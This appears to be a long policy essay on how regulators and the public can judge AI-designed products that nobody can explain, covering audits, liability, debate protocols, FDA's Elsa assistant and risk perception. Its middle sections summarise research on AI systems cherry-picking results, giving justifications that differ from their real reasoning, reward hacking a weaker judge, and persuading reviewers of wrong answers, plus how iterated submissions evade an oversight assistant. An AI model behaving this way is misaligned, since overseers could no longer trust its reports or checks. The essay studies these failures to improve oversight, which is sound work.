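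These figures may overstate the decline in review. With nearly three times as much code and a little under half as many comments per line, reviewers may be writing about as many comments in total as before. They also still reviewed about 80% of the changes with no detected AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The decline was clearer for accounts that automatically submit very large numbers of changes. The share of those changes that were reviewed fell from about half in early 2024 to less than 30% later, although it fell less among projects that were active throughout. People are still reviewing code, but they seem to be spreading their attention over more of it. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that comments are only a rough measure of understanding.

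No company has tried the audits yet. They also need auditors who know the subject as well as the staff do, which is a serious problem if the subject is an AI system's own theory. But the proposal sensibly exempts staff from explaining why an AI model behaves as it does beyond what experts in the industry generally understand.

A drug agency could make a similar exception for an unexplained molecule. The company's staff would not have to explain why the drug works, but they would have to know which tests the AI system ran, which ones the drug failed, what assumptions about patients the system used, and what changed after the last safety review. A similar audit at Boeing in 2016 would have required only ordinary engineering expertise and could have exposed the gaps in the chief engineer's knowledge.

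### When the author has nothing to lose

An AI system that writes a safety argument can't pay damages or go to prison, and it may not care whether the agency trusts its next application. The agency can still rely on a repeated trial or a re-analysis of patients' records, because neither depends on the author's good faith, and it can refuse an application whoever wrote it. But fines, lawsuits and the threat of losing the agency's trust have to fall on the company that runs the system.

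Laws against concealment may not be enough, because they mainly punish people for hiding what they know. Suppose 12 of an AI system's 10,000 simulations show liver failure, but nobody at the company reads those 12. The company can truthfully say it hid nothing, which gives it a reason not to look. An agency could close this gap by requiring companies to keep a complete record of the system's tests, search it for signs of harm and submit it with the application. A named manager could certify that the company had done this, much as American executives must personally certify their companies' accounts. Officials could search the record too, perhaps with their own AI tools.

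Legislators could also make the company pay for harm whether or not anyone there knew of the danger. European law holds manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but generally excuses them if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. With an AI-designed product, a court might have to decide whether a warning in a file that no human had read counts as scientific knowledge. Removing the excuse for such products would give companies a strong reason to read the files. It would also make them pay for harms that nobody could have foreseen, which might keep some useful drugs off the market.

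Even under strict liability, victims can recover only what the company is able to pay, as the owners of New Zealand's leaky homes found. An agency could require the maker of an unexplained product to buy insurance or set money aside before the first sale. An insurer would know no more about the science than the agency does, but it would have its own money at stake and could demand more tests before agreeing to a price. This would be feasible for a drug whose harms appear within a few years, but much harder for a persistent chemical, whose damage might appear after 40 years and cost more than any insurer could pay.

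## How capable an explaining assistant has to be

According to premise 4 of the pessimist's argument, only a system nearly as capable as the designer can explain the designer's science to people. But explaining can involve several jobs, which seem to need very different amounts of ability. To help an official judge an unexplained drug, an assistant could turn the design into claims that a laboratory can test, look for gaps in the company's safety case, or teach the official the theory.

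| Job | How much of the designer's ability it needs | Who could do it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Turning a design into claims and tests | Little, if the designer states its claims | The designer, with a weaker system or human specialists choosing among the tests |
| Finding gaps in a safety case | Little for missing tests and known hazards, perhaps nearly all of it for errors in the new theory | Humans and weaker systems for missing tests, a rival as strong as the designer for errors in the theory |
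| Teaching the theory | Unknown, but the teacher has to follow the theory to answer new questions about it | The designer or a system close to it, probably with human teachers |

Premise 4 is most plausible for teaching, which regulators can most easily do without.

### Why checking can be easier than finding

A driver planning a loop through ten towns has 181,440 loops to choose from, even ignoring the direction of travel. Finding one shorter than 500 km might take a great many attempts, but she can check the length of any proposed loop by adding up ten distances. She can therefore use a planner far better than she is, without knowing how it found the route.

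She would have much more trouble checking a claim that no loop is shorter than 500 km, because any of the 181,440 loops could be shorter. Clever methods can rule out many loops at once, but nobody knows a general check as quick as adding up ten distances.

A claim that a hazard exists is like the proposed loop. If an assistant says that a drug kills liver cells at a certain dose, a laboratory can test the claim within days, much as anyone could run the attack on HAWK. A claim that the drug is safe is more like the claim that no short loop exists. A weak assistant can therefore more easily give officials good grounds to refuse a product than to approve one. If it finds no hazards, that is little evidence of safety unless officials know how often it detects real ones.

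### Turning a design into tests

Suppose an AI system designs a drug and states that it works by blocking a particular enzyme. An assistant with a good knowledge of ordinary biology could suggest removing the enzyme's gene from some cells and then giving them the drug. If these cells respond as strongly as normal ones, the claim is wrong. The AI system that designed the drug could also propose such tests, and tests for hazards, because doing so doesn't require knowing what persuades officials.

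Some research systems already have checks built in. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of FunSearch, in which a language model writes programs and a separate evaluator runs them to see which ones work. Mathematicians can use the results without trusting the model's assessment of them. Self-assessment is less reliable. The developers of ChemCrow, a chemistry system, reported that GPT-4 could not reliably tell correct results from flawed ones in its own work.

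Officials also need to know that someone ran the tests as described and reported the bad results. Of the 24 research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records that outsiders need to reproduce a run. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026) describes an evaluation of two open-source "AI scientist" systems, which found that they chose favourable benchmarks and selected results after the fact, among other faults. Readers could easily miss these faults in the finished papers, and the evaluators needed the logs and code to detect them. A fairly weak assistant could search such logs, because the work takes patience and access more than scientific brilliance.

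Mo's main argument, published at a machine-learning conference in July 2026, is that scientists have less reason to trust an AI system's account of its own work than a colleague's. Scientists can't see inside a colleague's brain, but they can question the colleague, whose reputation suffers if the answers are unreliable. An AI system has nothing comparable to lose, and its stated justification may not reflect the reasoning that produced the result. Mo therefore wants research systems to record their actions automatically as they work.

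Such records would show what a system did, though not necessarily why. This hardly matters for the enzyme claim, because the cells will respond the same way whether or not the designer really reasoned about that enzyme. It matters much more if officials use the explanation to decide which tests a company can skip, because then nobody checks the part of the explanation they relied on.

### How debate could help a weak judge

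An assistant could easily find many gaps in a safety case without understanding the underlying theory. It could notice that no study lasted longer than eight weeks, or that three animals are missing from the final results. It could also compare the file with a list of past drug failures. Officials still should not take a report that finds no gaps at face value. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI for Auto-Research* that AI-written reviews of scientific papers can be coherent and still be too lenient or open to manipulation.

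A weak assistant may be unable to detect an error in the new theory itself. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way around this problem. Two equally strong AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a weaker judge, either a human or another AI system. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge only has to settle the narrow point on which they disagree.

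Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge may have to read. Call the debaters Alice and Bob. Alice writes down every step of a long calculation, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. The judge looks only at that step, its two inputs and its result. If the calculation has *s* steps, the judge has to read at most about

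log₂ *s* + 3

bits, most of which just say where the step is. For a million steps this comes to 23 bits. The judge could be quite incapable of doing the whole calculation.

The result depends on demanding assumptions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume the debaters have unlimited ability, so Bob will find an error if there is one. Each step must follow a fixed rule that the judge can apply. An honest debater must also be willing to expose the error, so the result doesn't cover debaters that cooperate to fool the judge. A safety case meets these conditions only in part. A judge can check the arithmetic behind a dose, but no fixed rule determines whether a slight rise in liver enzymes in four patients matters.

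Debaters with limited ability create another difficulty, known as the obfuscated arguments problem. Alice could split a false claim into 1,000 plausible steps and leave an error that Bob cannot find. He may be sure the conclusion is wrong, but if he has to guess which step is bad, he has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by making Alice lose if her argument is too sensitive to small errors. In its example, a claim counts as true if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 support her. If the claim is false, at most 49 really do, so at least 17 of her 66 are false. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one in four chance of finding a false one. After 11 independent picks, his chance is about 96%. If Alice had said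 that only 50 papers supported her, a single false one could leave her without a majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Bob can instead object that such an argument is too fragile, and Alice loses.

The debaters can break each paper's claim into smaller claims in the same way. With three levels, Bob's chance of catching Alice in one attempt can fall as low as 1 in 64, in which case he needs about 190 attempts for a 95% chance of catching her. That is a lot of work, but much less than checking all of the nearly one million claims at the bottom of the full tree.

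Bob needs no special insight into where the error is, which makes the method attractive for theories that nobody understands well. But the judge still has to evaluate the small claims correctly, and Alice can't use the method to defend every true theory. If an account of how a drug works depends on all 50 of its links being correct, it may be too fragile for the method even when they are. Regulators could still apply the idea by treating a safety argument with suspicion if one mistaken study would overturn it.

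### What weak judges have managed

Experiments on debate have given mixed results. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports on judgements by 507 people about little-known topics in science and technology, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). In each debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, with three turns each of up to 100 words. About half the people began with a false belief about the general topic.

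In the main condition, 41.3% of people chose the true statement before reading a debate and 57.6% did afterwards. In another group, people saw a single adviser argue for one statement, which might be the false one, and their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. Judging from the percentages, the groups had about 92 and 80 people, so the 9-point gap between their final accuracies has a margin of error of roughly 15 points. The evidence that debate helped people is therefore stronger than the evidence that it beat a single adviser. Guessing would give 50%, so an accuracy of 57.6% is far too low for approving drugs.

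Combining several people's judgements raised accuracy. It reached 62.5% when Carro and colleagues took a vote among small groups who had read a debate, and 65.3% when more confident people's votes counted for more. Letting people discuss the question after the debate didn't raise it further. Judgements that people held with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgements were that confident. An agency could have several reviewers vote separately, and order further tests when they are unsure.

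Carro and colleagues also used weaker AI models as judges. These are the results for five models that had not received any instruction about what to believe:

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

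Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, are unlikely to be due to chance. After debate, Gemma was no more accurate than a coin toss. A judge apparently needs some minimum ability to benefit from a debate, and below that level strong arguments on both sides may confuse it.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps. The experiments used programming problems and visual logic puzzles with answers that a computer could check. A strong model proposed an answer, the same model, acting as critic, agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker model decided whether the answer was right. For comparison, the weaker model also judged answers that the proposer defended without a critic.

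In three of the five pairs of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points out of 100 under the main set-up, mostly by helping the judge recognize wrong answers. In one of these pairs, the judge solved only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, while the stronger model solved 62.5%. So a judge can be much worse than the designer at finding answers and still make good use of a critic.

In the other two pairs the critic made no measurable difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without checking them. In the successful pairs, almost all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule, but the results suggest that before an agency relies on an AI critic, it should ask whether the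 critic is better than its reviewers at spotting errors and whether the reviewers check what the critic tells them.

Earlier studies help explain why the results vary so much. Akbir Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that human judges answered 88% of questions about a story correctly after a debate, compared with 60% without help. But only the debaters could read the story, so some of the gain came from the judges learning what it contained. Another 2024 study found smaller and less consistent gains when the judge could see the same material as the debaters. Regulators fall between these two cases, because they have the whole file but may not be able to follow all of it.

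A wider gap in ability also makes oversight harder. In 2025 Joshua Engels and colleagues measured this with four games, using a rating scale like the one for chess. With a gap of 400 points, the weaker player would win about one game in 11 in an even contest. For that gap, they estimated that chains of overseers, each supervising a stronger one, would succeed about 52% of the time in debate and less than 14% of the time in the other three games. All four rates fell as the supervised system grew stronger.

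Debate can thus help a weak judge evaluate a design, but it usually requires a critic about as strong as the designer, which partly supports premise 4. But the critic does not have to be good with people. A second science-only AI could attack the design and state its objections as predictions that a laboratory can test. The human-facing assistant would then only have to relay the predictions and help officials interpret the results.

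*Thoughts on Human Models*, in which Kumar and Garrabrant argued for AI that does not model people, lists debate among the methods that normally have a model of humans built in. But it suggests that some of the technical results might carry over if an independent algorithm replaced the human judge. A proof-checker could be the judge in mathematics. In drug research, experiments would have to do the judging, and they are probably too slow for the thousands of debates that training a critic might take.

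### Teaching chess ideas that no human had

The best evidence on teaching comes from AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program. It is a fairly good stand-in for a science-only AI because it learned by playing against itself, without using any human games. In 2023, Lisa Schut and colleagues tried to extract new ideas from it and teach them to some of the world's best players.

The researchers looked for patterns of activity inside AlphaZero's network that distinguished the lines of play it preferred from those it rejected, and kept the patterns that seemed unusual in human chess. To test whether a pattern could be taught, they trained a weaker version of the network on example positions and checked whether it began to choose AlphaZero's moves in other positions of the same kind. They dropped the patterns that the weaker version could not learn.

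Four top grandmasters then solved chess puzzles based on the remaining patterns, studied the moves AlphaZero would have played, and tried new puzzles of the same kinds. All four chose AlphaZero's moves more often than before. Nobody had explained the patterns to them in words, and AlphaZero had no model of what chess players know or find confusing. The researchers supplied the teaching method and used the weaker network as a trial student.

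The study shows that people can learn something from a superhuman system without a strong human-facing AI, but it has serious limits. It had only four participants, and no comparison group practised on similar puzzles without AlphaZero's help. The researchers had also removed the ideas that their trial student could not learn, so the results don't show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge is teachable. Chess ideas are easier to test than theories in biology, because a player can try one out in a few games. Picking the right move in a puzzle also takes much less understanding than explaining why it is right or knowing when the idea will fail.

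The best case for premise 4 is that an explaining assistant would have to do more than show examples. It would have to answer officials' new questions and notice when they had misunderstood something. An assistant that could not follow the theory itself could repeat the designer's account, as a textbook does, but its answers to new questions would be unreliable.

A highly capable system does not necessarily teach well. Claude's account of its Riemann proof was far too long for anyone to learn from. A weaker system that understood only the main ideas might be more useful to a student, provided someone could check its summary. But regulators do not usually need the whole theory. An official deciding whether a drug is safe for people with kidney disease needs to know how the body removes the drug, and pharmacologists can measure that.

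### A good explainer can also mislead

Kumar and Garrabrant's essay gives a reason to worry about any assistant that understands people well. In their example, a city wants an AI system to design its public transport. The builders first run the system on invented data, and it produces designs that look reasonable, with persuasive arguments and measurements to support them. If the system has a detailed model of what people approve of, it may have found a design that merely looks good, so the builders' approval is weaker evidence that the design is good.

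They say the builders want an independent audit, meaning a check whose errors the system has not learned to exploit. A system that has learned to exploit them is like a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject. She may still get high marks, but they are weaker evidence of what she knows.

To explain a drug well to officials, an assistant has to know what they already believe, which comparisons they will understand and where they are likely to get lost. The same knowledge would help it choose omissions that they won't notice. It might do this without intending to deceive if its training rewarded explanations that people liked.

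There is evidence that training of this kind can make wrong answers more convincing. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models with rewards based on human approval, then gave people a few minutes to judge the models' answers. The training did not make the models better at the tasks, but people accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18 points on programming problems.

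*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) found something similar with a weaker AI model in place of the people. They trained a model on competition mathematics and rewarded it when the weaker model accepted its solutions. The reward kept rising, but after a while the share of correct answers fell, because the model was learning to satisfy the weaker model instead of solving the problems.

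In another version, they added a critic that earned a reward whenever the judge rejected a solution. The share of correct answers then peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so the critic closed a bit less than half the gap. In early experiments, however, the critic exploited the judge's bias towards length by writing longer and longer critiques, and it won almost every time. Limiting critiques to 150 words solved this but left less room for careful explanation.

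An agency could reduce the danger by rewarding the assistant when officials who read its explanation correctly predict the results of experiments they have not seen, rather than when they say the explanation was clear. The assistant could still leave out whatever the experiments did not cover, but it would gain much less from an explanation that was merely pleasant to read.

A calculation shows how much the assistant's independence matters. Suppose companies submit 1,000 designs, of which 100 hide a serious hazard. An assistant catches 60% of the hazardous designs and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones, and the agency rejects every design it flags. Now suppose the designs have in effect been selected to get past this assistant, so that it catches only 10% of the hazardous ones.

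| | Assistant catches 60% | Assistant catches 10% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazardous designs that pass | 40 | 90 |
| Safe designs that pass | 855 | 855 |
| Hazardous share of the designs that pass | 4.5% | 9.5% |

Without an assistant, the share would be 10%. The same assistant, flagging safe designs at the same rate in both cases, cuts the share by more than half in the first case but hardly changes it in the second.

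A company could get a hazardous design past an agency's explaining assistant without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose the company can use the same assistant before it applies, and rewrites its safety case whenever the assistant objects. It may sincerely believe that it is fixing the problems. But if each version has an independent 40% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of five does is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%.

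Kumar and Garrabrant noticed a version of this effect. When people reject a flawed design and then adjust the system that made it, they push the process towards designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant thought this pressure was weaker than the pressure from a system with its own model of humans, because it acts less often. That is reasonable if engineers revise each design by hand, but less reassuring if a company can automatically produce and test thousands of revisions in a night.

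An agency could deny companies access to its assistant and require them to report every version they tried. It could also use two assistants. If the second catches 60% of the hazards that the first misses, with another 5% of false alarms, the hazardous share falls from 4.5% to about 1.9%. If both miss the same hazards, the share stays above 4%. A weaker assistant that misses different hazards may therefore be more useful than a second copy of a strong one.

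### The AI tools that regulators already use

The FDA launched an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025 to help staff read, write and summarise documents. By December 2025 more than 70% of staff were using it, according to agency figures reported in *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees* (Mendez, 2025). That month the agency gave staff AI agents for more complex tasks, including reviewing products before they go on sale. Since an executive order in September 2026, the FDA (2026) has been replacing the term "artificial intelligence" on its website with "super intelligence". The new term applies to AI in general and doesn't mean that Elsa is superhuman.

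Early versions of Elsa made serious mistakes. Three FDA employees told CNN, according to Gizmodo, that Elsa made up studies. One employee considered it unreliable for anything staff had no time to double-check. Athni notes in *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* that the agency has since moved Elsa from Anthropic's Claude to Google's Gemini.

In May 2026 the FDA (2026) released Elsa 4.0 and began connecting it to a platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data systems. Reviewers can now search across these systems instead of uploading documents one at a time. This could save a great deal of effort, because staff used to spend about half their time gathering information for a review, according to officials cited in Skadden's *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting*. But Athni warns that a mistake in finding or combining data could now carry through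 the whole review.

The officials gave one measured result, an accuracy of 98% when AI helps to black out confidential business information in documents for release. That doesn't show whether reviewers find more hazards with Elsa. *Semantic Search of FDA Guidance Documents Using Generative AI* reports less encouraging results on a task closer to review, answering questions about the agency's own guidance. With GPT-4 Turbo, the best of the five models tested, 13.4% of the tool's answers contained incorrect information or nothing relevant, and another 17% left out part of the expected answer. Newer models would very likely do better, so these figures are a poor guide to Elsa 4.0.

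The FDA also uses AI in toxicology to help assess how harmful a substance is from published studies. At the conference that Skadden covered, Steven Musser, a senior FDA official, said a major weakness is that an AI tool might report that 100 papers find a substance dangerous and three do not, without accounting for which studies were well designed. Its answers may also change when someone repeats the question. An explaining assistant that only counts papers would be of little use for an unfamiliar drug, where one careful experiment could matter more than all the other evidence.

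The agency wants AI to take part in trials as well. Mintz's *FDA in Flux* describes two trials from which the FDA receives results as they come in. Officials envisage that companies' AI will eventually help to collect and interpret the data, and that the FDA's AI will then interpret what the companies report. The agency has said it should receive data only after an initial analysis, not large amounts of data on individual patients. This could speed up early trials considerably. But if a company's AI misreads a side effect, the FDA's AI may never receive the record that would reveal the mistake. Reviewers would still need patients' records before approval, since such records exposed the problems with paroxetine.

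The FDA says that its experts verify Elsa's inputs, analysis and use of outputs, but it may not have enough experts to do this. The health department dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and later began to rehire some (Athni). In November 2026 the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA has over 1k open jobs*). It has also lost its chief AI officer and acting chief information officer, and a commissioner who had promoted Elsa has stepped down (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). Athni also writes that reviewers who rely on AI summaries may gradually lose the skill to notice errors in the original evidence.

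Skadden advises companies to run their submissions through AI before filing. This is a sensible way for an honest company to find mistakes. But if many companies use the same kind of model as the FDA and revise their files until it flags no more problems, the FDA will receive files selected to pass that kind of model, and its own assistant will be less able to find the problems that remain.

The FDA could measure how much Elsa helps its reviewers. It already has a tool called REN Bench for checking the outputs of language models against its own data. It could also give reviewers old, unpublished applications whose hazards later came to light, with half the reviewers using Elsa and half working without it. Comparing how many hazards each group found, and how many false alarms each raised, would directly measure Elsa's value. The agency would also need to include files that someone had revised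 repeatedly to get past Elsa, because reviewers using it might catch far fewer hazards in those than in ordinary files.

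## What the public has to judge and how people do it

When an agency approves a product that nobody can explain, ordinary people still have to judge whether the benefits are worth the risks, and whether it is fair that some people bear more of the risk than others. They also have to decide whether the institutions in charge deserve trust, and sometimes whether to use the product themselves.

These questions need different kinds of knowledge. Suppose a doctor offers an unexplained drug to a woman with scarred lungs. To weigh benefits against risks, she needs to know how much longer people lived on the drug and how many of them had serious side effects. She decides for herself how much nausea an extra year of life is worth. Now suppose a company wants to build a reactor with an unexplained coolant near a small town. Engineers have to estimate how much radiation could escape, but they have no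 special authority to say whether the town should take that risk to give a distant city cheap electricity. To decide whether to trust the regulator, residents need to know how it has behaved, such as whether it published bad news about earlier plants.

Knowing the mechanism matters most when people decide whether to use a technology themselves. If the woman also takes a blood thinner that no trial tested alongside the drug, a doctor who doesn't know how the drug works may only be able to tell her that nobody has checked whether the two are safe together.

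Citizens can therefore answer most of these questions without understanding the theory, as long as someone gives them reliable facts about a technology's effects. Psychologists and pollsters have studied how far people actually judge technologies this way.

### Dreaded and unknown risks

In the late 1970s the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked groups of Americans to rank hazards by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon put nuclear power first out of 30 activities and technologies, while a group of risk experts put it 20th. The experts ranked X-rays seventh, and the League members ranked them 22nd. The experts' rankings closely followed estimates of how many people each hazard killed in a year. Non-experts could also estimate those deaths fairly well, but they considered other things besides deaths when they judged risk.

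The researchers also asked about the qualities of each hazard, such as whether people choose to face it and whether scientists understand it. Most of the answers fell into two clusters. "Dread" covers hazards that people feel they can't control, or that could kill many people at once. "Unknown" covers hazards that are new, invisible, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by science.

A technology that no one can explain would score very high on parts of the second cluster, the unknown. But dread predicted people's ratings of risk, and their wish for strict regulation, much better than the unknown did. Few patients seem to mind, for example, that nobody can fully explain how paracetamol works. An unexplained reactor would therefore probably alarm people far more than an unexplained pill, largely for the same reasons that ordinary reactors do.

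Unfamiliarity with a technology may matter more after something goes wrong. Slovic argued that people treat an accident with an unfamiliar technology as a signal that experts have lost control of it, so even a small accident can cause an enormous reaction. This reaction would be reasonable for a product nobody can explain. When one batch of an ordinary alloy cracks, metallurgists can often identify which other parts are at risk, but if nobody knows why the alloy was strong, people have good reason to worry about every part made from it.

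The main criticism of this research is that it relies on averages. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg pointed out that dread and the unknown explain most of the differences between hazards' average ratings, but only about a fifth of the differences between individuals' ratings. He also found that people's sense that a technology tampers with nature predicted their fears better than its newness did.

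More recent data also suggest that unfamiliar technologies don't always frighten people. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, asked 1,070 people, mostly students and paid online participants, to rate 33 hazards on scales from 1 to 7. Biotechnology's average ratings were low both for how much people felt they knew about it (3.15) and for risk (3.16), while smoking's were high for both (5.77 and 5.53). However, participants were rating their own knowledge, and they might react differently if they learned that scientists don't understand a product either.

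### Does knowing more science make people more favourable?

Scientists have often assumed that people oppose new technologies because they don't understand them, a view critics call the deficit model. *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008) tested it with 193 national surveys conducted in 40 countries between 1989 and 2004. The surveys included short quizzes. One true-or-false item stated that ordinary tomatoes contain no genes but genetically modified (GM) ones do. For each survey, Allum and colleagues calculated how closely quiz scores correlated with favourable attitudes among people of similar age, sex and education.

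The average coefficient was 0.08, so people who scored one standard deviation higher on the quiz had more favourable attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations. If both measures follow a bell curve, someone who knows more science than 84% of the population would typically have a more favourable attitude than about 53%. The link was stronger for attitudes to science in general, at 0.14. For GM food, it was close to zero when the quiz covered general science and about 0.07 when it covered biology and genetics.

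Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, later examined 149,014 people in 144 countries and got a similar figure for general attitudes, 0.158. The link between knowledge and attitudes was positive in every country except Morocco. But they acknowledge that their measure of knowledge was weak. It had three questions, one of which asked whether people had ever heard of a vaccine.

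Both analyses measured general attitudes and textbook facts at one moment, so they can't show what would happen if people learned more. Experiments can test this better. In *Modifying attitudes about modified foods*, McPhetres and Rutjens report that people who learned about the science of GM food over five weeks became more favourable towards it. Teaching can therefore change attitudes, at least when the science is known and mostly reassuring. Nobody could teach the public the science behind an unexplained product. But the surveys suggest that the resulting loss of support might be small, because people's knowledge of the science is only weakly related to their opinion of a technology.

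### Opponents who think they know

How much people think they know may matter more. In a study published in 2019, Philip Fernbach and colleagues surveyed 501 American adults about genetically modified food. People rated how strongly they opposed it and how well they understood it, then answered 15 true-or-false questions about science. The stronger their opposition, the lower they tended to score and the better they thought they understood the subject. On the researchers' fitted line, the strongest opponents scored about 8 points lower than people with no opposition, on a scale from −45 to 45, and rated their understanding about 1.6 points higher on a seven-point scale.

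A similar pattern appeared for gene therapy and in a separate survey of the United States, France and Germany, though the link with low scores was weaker in France and Germany. The pattern was not clear for climate change, perhaps because political loyalty matters more on that issue. Light, Fernbach and colleagues (2022) extended the work to seven issues in *Knowledge overconfidence is associated with anti-consensus views on controversial scientific issues*.

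The original scale ran from no opposition to extreme opposition, so it could not distinguish enthusiasts from people who didn't care. Fonseca, Pettitt and colleagues corrected this in a survey of 2,051 British adults (*People with more extreme attitudes towards science have self-confidence in their understanding*, 2023). People with strong views in either direction felt they understood genetics well, but only the strongest supporters actually did. The most negative group had only 47 people on one question and 29 on the other.

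Other results are mixed. *Public attitudes toward genetic modification in dairy cattle* found that 21% of the people most confident in their knowledge were extremely opposed, compared with 10% to 14% of the rest. *Examining the Gap between Science and Public Opinion about Genetically Modified Food* found that people who felt they knew more were more likely to accept that GM food is safe. None of these surveys shows that overconfidence causes opposition, because people who already dislike GM food may feel that they have thought about it a great deal.

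Dismissing opponents because they fail a science quiz would also be a mistake. A person who objects that one company would control the seed supply doesn't need to know that electrons are smaller than atoms. In one of Fernbach's surveys, however, 73% of people gave food safety or health as their main reason for opposing GM food, and science is relevant to those concerns.

The usual way to expose overconfidence about a technology is to give the correct explanation, which officials could not do if nobody understood the technology. If someone thinks that only genetically modified tomatoes have genes, officials can explain that all tomatoes do. But if someone were confident in a false theory about an unexplained drug, officials could only point to results, for instance that patients who took the drug did not get the disease the theory predicts.

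### Trust when knowledge runs out

People who can't judge a technology directly may rely on whoever manages it. Siegrist and Cvetkovich (2000), in *Perception of Hazards*, asked 91 people about 25 hazards. Those who trusted the authorities saw much less risk and more benefit in hazards that people knew little about, but trust made no significant difference for familiar hazards. If this pattern holds, trust would largely determine how people judge an unexplained technology.

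Pauer and colleagues tried to repeat this result directly in their larger study and failed. People who trusted the authorities more saw less risk, however much they felt they knew. Each additional standard deviation of trust was associated with perceived risk that was 0.15 standard deviations lower among people who felt they knew little and 0.18 lower among those who felt they knew a lot. That small difference is in the opposite direction to the original finding.

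Pauer and colleagues then looked for another explanation and found that trust mattered slightly more to people who felt they had little control over a hazard (0.13) than to people who felt they had a lot (0.10). They had not committed to this analysis in advance, so the result is tentative. It would apply more to a reactor than to a drug, because patients can stop taking a pill.

It is also unclear whether people accept a technology because they trust the regulator, or trust the regulator because it approved something they like. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, acknowledges that most of the research uses surveys, which provide little evidence about cause, and that the importance of trust varies by hazard and group.

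Trusting an institution helps people only if it deserves that trust. Bearth and Siegrist (2021), in *The Social Amplification of Risk Framework*, question the common view that low public trust is a defect to repair. People were right to trust the US aviation regulator less after the Boeing crashes. If the public trusted every regulator equally, it would give regulators no reason to improve.

People can use agreement among experts as a cue without knowing any science. In the experiments in *How Convincing Is a Crowd*, each participant judged 60 claims on a mock social-media site, and nearly everyone moved towards a view that all the other users shared. The effect was stronger for claims with a definite right answer. Experts could honestly agree that a trial of an unexplained product was sound, but their agreement on anything beyond the trial would be weak evidence if they all relied on the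 same AI system.

### What recent surveys asked

Recent polls provide plenty of data on attitudes to AI in medicine and to regulators, but very little on attitudes to products that an AI system designed. The closest is a June 2026 poll by Echo Group, an AI company, about a University of Cambridge coronavirus vaccine that the company described as the first AI-designed vaccine to pass a Phase 1 trial. Of the respondents, 37% chose "concerned about AI in medical treatments", 31% were curious but wanted more results first, and 28% were excited about faster vaccine development. These results are hard to interpret because the options mix feelings about AI in general with feelings about speed. The company's summary also doesn't make clear who the respondents were.

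Better surveys have asked about AI in care. The polling firm SSRS surveyed 1,007 American adults in January 2026 and found that 42% were open to AI being part of their care, down from 52% in 2024. The survey's sponsor, Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center (2026), reports that 51% had relied on AI for important health decisions without consulting a professional. People's general views on AI are evidently a poor guide to what they do when they want an answer. Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare* (2026) reports that 62.9% of 1,000 adults would trust only a human provider to adjust their medicines. That question concerns who makes decisions about a patient, so someone could insist on a human doctor and still take a pill designed by an AI system.

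Pew Research Center found that Americans are often unsure whether their doctors use AI and want to know if they do. That is a good reason to disclose it, but wanting disclosure doesn't necessarily mean that people have a concern they have thought through. *What consumers don't know about genetically modified food* (2023) reports that nearly as many Americans wanted compulsory labels on food that contains DNA as on GM food, although almost all food contains DNA. In the same national survey, most people preferred to leave decisions about GM food to experts when given that option.

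The share of Americans who trust the country's main health agencies, including the FDA, fell from about 75% in 2024 to 67% in 2025 and 60% to 62% in 2026, according to Partnership to End Addiction. In a February 2026 poll covered in CIDRAP's *Americans increasingly trust career scientists, not leaders, at CDC, NIH, and FDA*, 67% were confident in those agencies' career scientists but only 43% in their leaders. If experienced reviewers left, the FDA would therefore lose some of the people the public trusts most, as well as their skills.

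People also seem to want those reviewers to be strict. In a March 2026 POLITICO poll of 3,851 people, respondents preferred rigorous standards for new drugs to earlier access with less complete safety testing, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter that campaigns for stricter drug regulation. People dying of a disease that a new drug might treat might prefer earlier access.

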